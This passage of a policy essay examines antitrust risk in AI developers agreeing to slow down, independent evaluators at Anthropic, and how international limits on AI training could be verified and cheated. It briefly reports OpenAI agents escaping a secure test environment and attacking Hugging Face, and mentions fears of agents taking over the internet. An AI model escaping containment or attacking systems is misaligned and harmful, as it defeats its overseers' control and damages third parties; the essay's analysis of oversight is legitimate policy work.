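- The next day, Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, confirmed that its cooperation with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies showed they knew the legal risk when they asked for a waiver, and showed intent when they went ahead without one. Public promises help rivals trust one another, but they also give a court evidence of an agreement.

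The companies' strongest defence may be that they never agreed on anything definite. A company may legally slow down on its own, even after seeing a rival do so. In an assurance game, restraint could spread this way without an agreement. The table gives a rough guide to how section 1 treats different ways of slowing AI development.

| What developers do | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|
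| Each decides by itself to slow down | Lawful |
| They jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| They agree on common safety tests | Courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition |
| They agree to delay or weaken their models | Most likely to be illegal |
| They obey a federal law that limits pace | Lawful |

An agreement among AI developers to delay deployment may violate antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court replied that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. A judge might be more lenient with AI developers because their products could harm people far beyond their customers,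 but developers cannot count on that.

Even a small legal risk can make a company need more confidence in its rival before it should wait. In the assurance game between two AI companies described earlier, joint waiting is worth 4 to each, and a company should wait if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If the risk of a lawsuit lowers that payoff to 3.5, the company needs to be 67% confident. If it lowers the payoff to 3, waiting is not the better choice even when the company is certain that its rival will wait. An exemption could restore the original payoffs, but the companies would still have to trust each other.

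Amodei wrote that the government wouldn't need to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Such a waiver might cover the exchange of test results and accident reports but not an agreement on speed, which is what the plaintiffs object to.

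People across the political spectrum were suspicious of the request. The administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the leading companies from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls it a ruse, although it supports talks on AI safety. Even if the request is sincere, granting it could be dangerous, because competitors that can lawfully discuss delays also have an opportunity to discuss prices. Having a government official at these discussions would reduce that danger.

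The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei did so on 30 November, when he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI building ever better AI.

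A law would bind developers that had not signed any agreement, and they could obey it without breaking antitrust law, but it has to pass first. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

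### Who should set the pace

Some critics, including the plaintiffs in the antitrust case, agree with Amodei that AI is dangerous but object to letting its developers decide how to deal with the danger. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

Karpf makes this argument most fully. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya went further and accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in his own company.

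A proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still be good for everyone else. Amodei responds to the charge of self-interest by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders could judge that claim better if Anthropic supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have also raised objections about who decides. Smaller companies and the public both have reason to care about this. If every developer had to keep to the same rate of progress, a company two years behind would stay two years behind, so a limit chosen by the leaders could protect their position. The public bears part of the risk and would lose some of the benefits of faster progress, but it has no vote in a private agreement.

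Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would give it time to deliberate. Critics could reasonably object that the companies would choose the pace before the public had deliberated. But waiting for a public decision also has a drawback if AI advances quickly in the meantime. One compromise would be a short-term agreement, supervised by the government, that expires unless the legislature renews it.

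### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic began to keep its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

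Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit them because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as Anthropic's own staff for similar work, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic paid them as much as its staff, they would depend on it. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

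METR's first results give some evidence both for and against its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would have been less likely to publish the second finding. But the disagreement was fairly mild, and it doesn't show what would happen if METR wanted to stop a profitable release. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

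Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence for them.

Anthropic said that it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. This reason is legitimate, and it shows why competitors find it hard to share safety information. But it leaves rivals with METR's word instead of the evidence, which may be enough for those that trust METR but will tell the others little. Evaluators that several rivals choose together might be easier for all of them to believe.

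### Has anyone slowed down?

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Halving that rate would only return Anthropic roughly to its earlier pace. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

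The finding means that Anthropic's precautions had not kept progress at the old rate, but it doesn't prove that the company broke its word. Much of the work behind the October results came before Amodei's essay, nobody knows how fast the company would have moved without its concern for safety, and it has not promised to slow down by a particular amount. The finding also means that a company that slows down alone now gives up about twice as much progress for each month of delay as it used to.

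OpenAI has publicly given up more. In August, before Amodei proposed his plan, it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. In late September, it paused training a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September.

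OpenAI shelved a finished model without a binding agreement, even though doing so was costly. This suggests that a developer sometimes has enough reason of its own to hold back, whether it fears an accident, lawsuits or bad publicity. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, after a gap of weeks rather than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. OpenAI was also responding to problems with its own models, so the episode can't show whether it would slow down in return for a rival doing the same.

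Google did not visibly follow OpenAI's example. On 18 November, it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Frequent releases are an imperfect measure of pace, since a company can divide the same progress into smaller steps or release models it trained months earlier. Google's models may also have passed every safety test the company considered necessary. But rivals would have had little reason to believe that Google had slowed down.

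The same releases could help the companies in court, since subscribers can hardly claim damages for slower improvement if their products kept improving as fast as before. But to convince rivals, a company would have to show that it had held back a model or limited its research because others were holding back too, and that it could safely have gone faster on its own. None of the decisions made public by early December meets that test.

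## Agreements between states and how they could be checked

A government can force the developers on its own territory to slow down, but it can't force a rival government to do the same. States that want mutual restraint need to be able to see what their rivals are doing and to respond to cheating in a way that leaves the cheater worse off.

### Four levels of agreement

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and he ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The table lists them from easiest to hardest, and its first two columns follow 凤凰网's account of the essay.

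| Agreement | What each state promises | What its rivals have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Not to use AI to make biological weapons, for example | Whether it has a secret weapons programme |
| Shared testing | To test frontier models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | The test results, and whether any model skipped the tests |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | To cap how fast AI helps to build better AI | What AI does inside its laboratories |
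| General slowdown or pause | To train more capable models much more slowly, or not at all for a time | What every large group of AI chips is doing |

Amodei considers a speed limit on self-improvement just about possible and a general slowdown unlikely any time soon, according to 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026). The main obstacle is proving that a company has stopped.

He compares the speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers but kept their deterrents. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos. Because nobody can measure how fast AI improves AI, an agreement on AI would have to limit something measurable, such as the computing power developers use for training.

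Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic pointed to another Cold War model, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. That treaty banned a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one proved a violation. A speed limit on AI development would be harder to check, because developers would still use AI for research and inspectors would have to judge how much was too much.

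Some agreements are easy to sign but hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A ban on using AI for such weapons would be just as hard to verify, but states might still sign it because they would give up little and they all want to keep these weapons away from terrorists. Verification matters much more for a pause or a speed limit on AI development, because those agreements require a real sacrifice.

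### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down further, he expects those projects to pull ahead, run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps let China dominate democracies militarily. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this argument. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei imagined a two-year lead, of which the United States might spend six months on safety.

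Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and halves its speed. The result depends on what China does.

| China's speed | Time until China catches up | Extra time the United States gains |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24 months | 12 months |
| Three quarters of normal | 48 months | 24 months |
| Half of normal | Never | No limit |

Amodei's claim is correct if China continues at full speed. But an agreement is useful even if China slows down less than the United States does. If China slows down by half as much, the extra time doubles.

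Using up the whole lead would be risky because nobody can measure it exactly. If the United States were only 6 months ahead, China would catch up after a year. Bauschard also asks which kind of lead matters, since one country could have the best models while the other has more robots, factories or drones. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

Amodei wants the United States to widen its AI lead over China before using that lead to slow down. Anthropic has described a future in which the United States closes loopholes in its chip export controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and ends up 12 to 24 months ahead, according to The Decoder. 凤凰网 reports that Amodei wants to extend the lead over the next three to five years, but he also fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. A lead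 that takes years to build would come too late to allow a slowdown this winter.

A wider American lead could also make China less willing to sign an agreement, since a pause would lock in its disadvantage. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a similar point about superintelligence.

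*America First* asks whether the United States needs an agreement, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. The case for the United States slowing down alone is stronger if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, but it is a weak basis for policy while the extent of that copying is disputed.

### What inspectors could see

Most proposals for verification start with chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them and very few companies can make the best ones. Inspections could work like this:

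1. Each state declares its AI chips and the data centres that house them. Inspectors compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records and customs data.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and check that the power use fits the declared work.
3. They find out what the chips have been computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, and inspectors repeat short stretches of it to see whether it really produces those snapshots.
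4. Intelligence agencies search for undeclared sites using satellite images, electricity data and import records. Staff who know of a violation can report it through a protected channel.

Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips instead of all of them. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine 300 chips have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. This is true whether the developer owns 100,000 chips or a million, provided that the snapshots are genuine.

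Satellites are less useful for checking agreements on AI than they were for missiles. EM360Tech points out that ordinary AI work uses the same chips and data centres as frontier training. From above, a data centre that answers customers' questions looks like one that is training a new model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed technical reports on the subject. It finds that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation and they were fully independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would expose it. But a government that controls a site might defeat several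 layers at once by replacing the devices and threatening the staff.

Baker and colleagues add that developers have yet to build or stress-test much of this technology. It would have to resist tampering by a state that owns the building it is installed in. It would also have to reveal whether a rule was broken without revealing military or trade secrets, since China, for example, would regard a US inspector who could read everything on a Chinese chip as a spy.

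Even with perfect monitoring devices, it would be hard to detect the theft of a finished model, which fits on a few disks, or ideas for better training methods, which researchers keep in their heads. Better training methods also weaken any limit on computing power. If they cut the computing power needed for a given model by two thirds every year, the limit would have to fall at the same rate to stay equally strict.

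Self-improvement is even harder to monitor. An AI agent that designs experiments runs on the same chips as one that writes a customer's software, so inspectors would have to read the agents' work to tell them apart. No published method is known to do this reliably without exposing the developer's secrets. Verification is therefore least ready for a limit on self-improvement, the limit that Amodei puts at the edge of what is possible.

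### When cheating pays

Whether a state can cheat undetected depends on how likely it is to be caught each month and how many months it needs. The table covers a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law on frontier AI starts to apply. It assumes that each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 achieves, and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The monthly chances of detection are invented.

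| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time needed | Monthly chance of detection | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 7.9 years | 2% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months | 10% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 70% | 32% |

If a state gains three times as much from success as it loses by getting caught, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 25%. The project with 1,000 chips is too slow to be worth trying. The one with 10,000 chips is worth trying, but inspectors could deter it by raising the monthly chance of detection from 10% to 15%, because even a small increase compounds over nine months. To deter the largest project, they would need about a 77% chance of finding it within a month. Newer chips shorten all these times and so favour the cheater.

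A lower limit on training is easier to break in secret. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand hidden chips could complete such a run in a month. The draft therefore also requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

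A state could also cheat openly. Suppose two countries agree to pause, and each keeps a million chips in declared data centres to serve its customers. Either could expel the inspectors and finish the same training run in three days. The other would know immediately, but that wouldn't help much if it needed more than three days to respond. Arms controllers use the term "breakout time" for the time a state needs to get from compliance to the forbidden result.

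States could lengthen the time needed to break out of an agreement by splitting their chips into small groups with slow connections between them, or by using chips that stop working unless both governments keep renewing their permission. But slow connections would make some ordinary AI services worse, and shared control would let a rival switch off part of a country's economy in a dispute.

The gain from cheating also depends on how fast the other state can catch up. If that state restarts its own research the day it discovers a breach, a cheater caught after three months has a lead of about three months. That may be too little to justify ending the agreement, unless it is enough to win the race. Monitoring helps partly because earlier detection shortens the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, as summarised by Import AI (2026), competitors always stop eventually if monitoring is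 precise enough.

False alarms are a further danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is cheating, and the inspection system detects 90% of real breaches but also raises an alarm in 10% of honest years. Then only about a third of alarms are real. A state that resumed racing after every alarm would usually be punishing an honest partner. An agreement would need a way to settle suspicions, such as a short-notice inspection, before any state was entitled to leave.

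### Lessons from ozone, carbon and trade

Even perfect inspections don't give a state a reason to join an agreement. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), written by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on experience of this problem in climate change, nuclear safety and public health.

The economist Scott Barrett distinguished several kinds of global public good in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country could pay to deflect an asteroid and everyone would be safe. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country, because the disease could spread again from any country where it remained. A published method for making AI safe is like the asteroid defence, since only one developer has to discover it if others adopt it. Preventing the release of a catastrophically dangerous model is more like eradicating smallpox, because one careless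 developer could release such a model even if all the others held back.

Barrett's best-known comparison is between two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but the United States never ratified it and Canada left.

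In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett explains the difference between the Montreal and Kyoto protocols mainly by incentives. The American government estimated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if it acted alone. The Montreal Protocol also restricted members' trade in these chemicals with non-members. Under Kyoto, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus a further 30%, but nothing forced it to do so, and it could avoid the penalty by leaving the treaty.

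Trade restrictions can make a treaty enforce itself. Suppose there are ten countries, each loses 3 by joining, and each loses 1 for every country on the other side of the trade barrier between members and non-members. If three others have joined, a country loses 9 by joining (3 for joining and 6 in trade with outsiders) and only 3 by staying out. If eight others have joined, it loses 4 by joining and 8 by staying out. The two losses are equal when six others have joined. A country does better to stay out if fewer have joined and to join if more have, so the restrictions have turned a social dilemma into an assurance game. A treaty can get past this tipping point by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it, as the Montreal Protocol did.

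AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol. A few companies make the advanced chips, just as a few made the ozone-depleting chemicals, so members of an agreement could cut off supplies to a state that stayed out. A state that believed an AI disaster was likely enough would also expect to benefit from restraint at home, whatever other states did.

But chemical companies could develop substitutes, while an army that wants a more powerful AI model has no substitute for it. The threat of exclusion is also weaker against China, because the United States already restricts its access to chips, and those existing restrictions give China no reason to sign. The United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep them in place while the two countries negotiate.

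The Kyoto Protocol is the closer political parallel. In 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Senators would presumably be just as unwilling to approve an AI treaty that left out China. Even so, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast in an October 2026 poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). An important difference from Kyoto is that each tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting does some good even if others do nothing, while restraint by one AI developer may achieve little if another crosses a dangerous threshold anyway.

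In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a remedy for free riding on climate policy. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, modest tariffs attract many members when the carbon price is fairly low, but few when it is very high. An AI club could offer members chips, cloud services and shared safety research, and put a tariff on imports from non-members.

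A club's power to enforce AI rules through tariffs would depend on what outsiders stood to gain by ignoring them. Suppose a country exports $500 billion of goods a year to the club. A 3% tariff would cost it at most about $15 billion. If ignoring the rules were worth $100 billion a year to its AI industry, the tariff would have to be at least 20% to offset the gain, and the country would probably retaliate. A club could persuade middle-sized economies to adopt common safety tests, but it would have much less influence over a state that expected AI to give it military dominance, because no tariff could outweigh that.

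### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The United States and China have taken some small steps. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would restrict neither country, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, China would need to hear quickly that the attack was an accident.

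China has long been officially more open to international rules than to American leadership of them. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI that stays under human control and that people can review, monitor and trace. It also opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls AI an international public good and supports shared risk assessment. The government also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

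These documents are compatible with shared testing, but they are hard to reconcile with a club that excludes China or with a plan to widen the American lead before slowing down. They support traceable AI in general terms but do not offer to open Chinese data centres to foreign inspectors, which would be a much larger commitment.

Less official voices have been suspicious of Anthropic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it called for a slowdown in June. After Amodei's September essay, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relayed criticism from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The Chinese business site Huxiu contrasted Amodei with Altman, who puts more emphasis on common safety rules for the two countries.

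The sharpest dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials and AI companies accuse Chinese developers of copying American models this way, and according to The Decoder, Anthropic's preferred future includes legislation against the practice. But distillation is also a standard technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is uncertain how much of China's progress depends on copying American models.

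How much China relies on distillation matters for any agreement. If it relies on it heavily, an American slowdown would slow China too, but limits on chips would not block one of the cheapest ways to catch up. A ban on distillation would be hard to enforce, because an American company can see the questions its model answers but often can't tell who controls the accounts that send them.

The United Nations has wider membership but even less power to restrain anyone. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but does not prescribe policy, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India since 2023 have produced declarations and voluntary commitments.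 None of these processes has created a binding limit on frontier AI or a right to inspect a data centre.

The American think tank IFP recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together. This work would be useful even if neither government wanted to slow down yet, because the tools requested in *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees had signed by late 2026, take years to build. The US and China could start with a trial in which each tries to hide a forbidden training run in a data centre that holds no secrets, while the other's inspectors try to find it.
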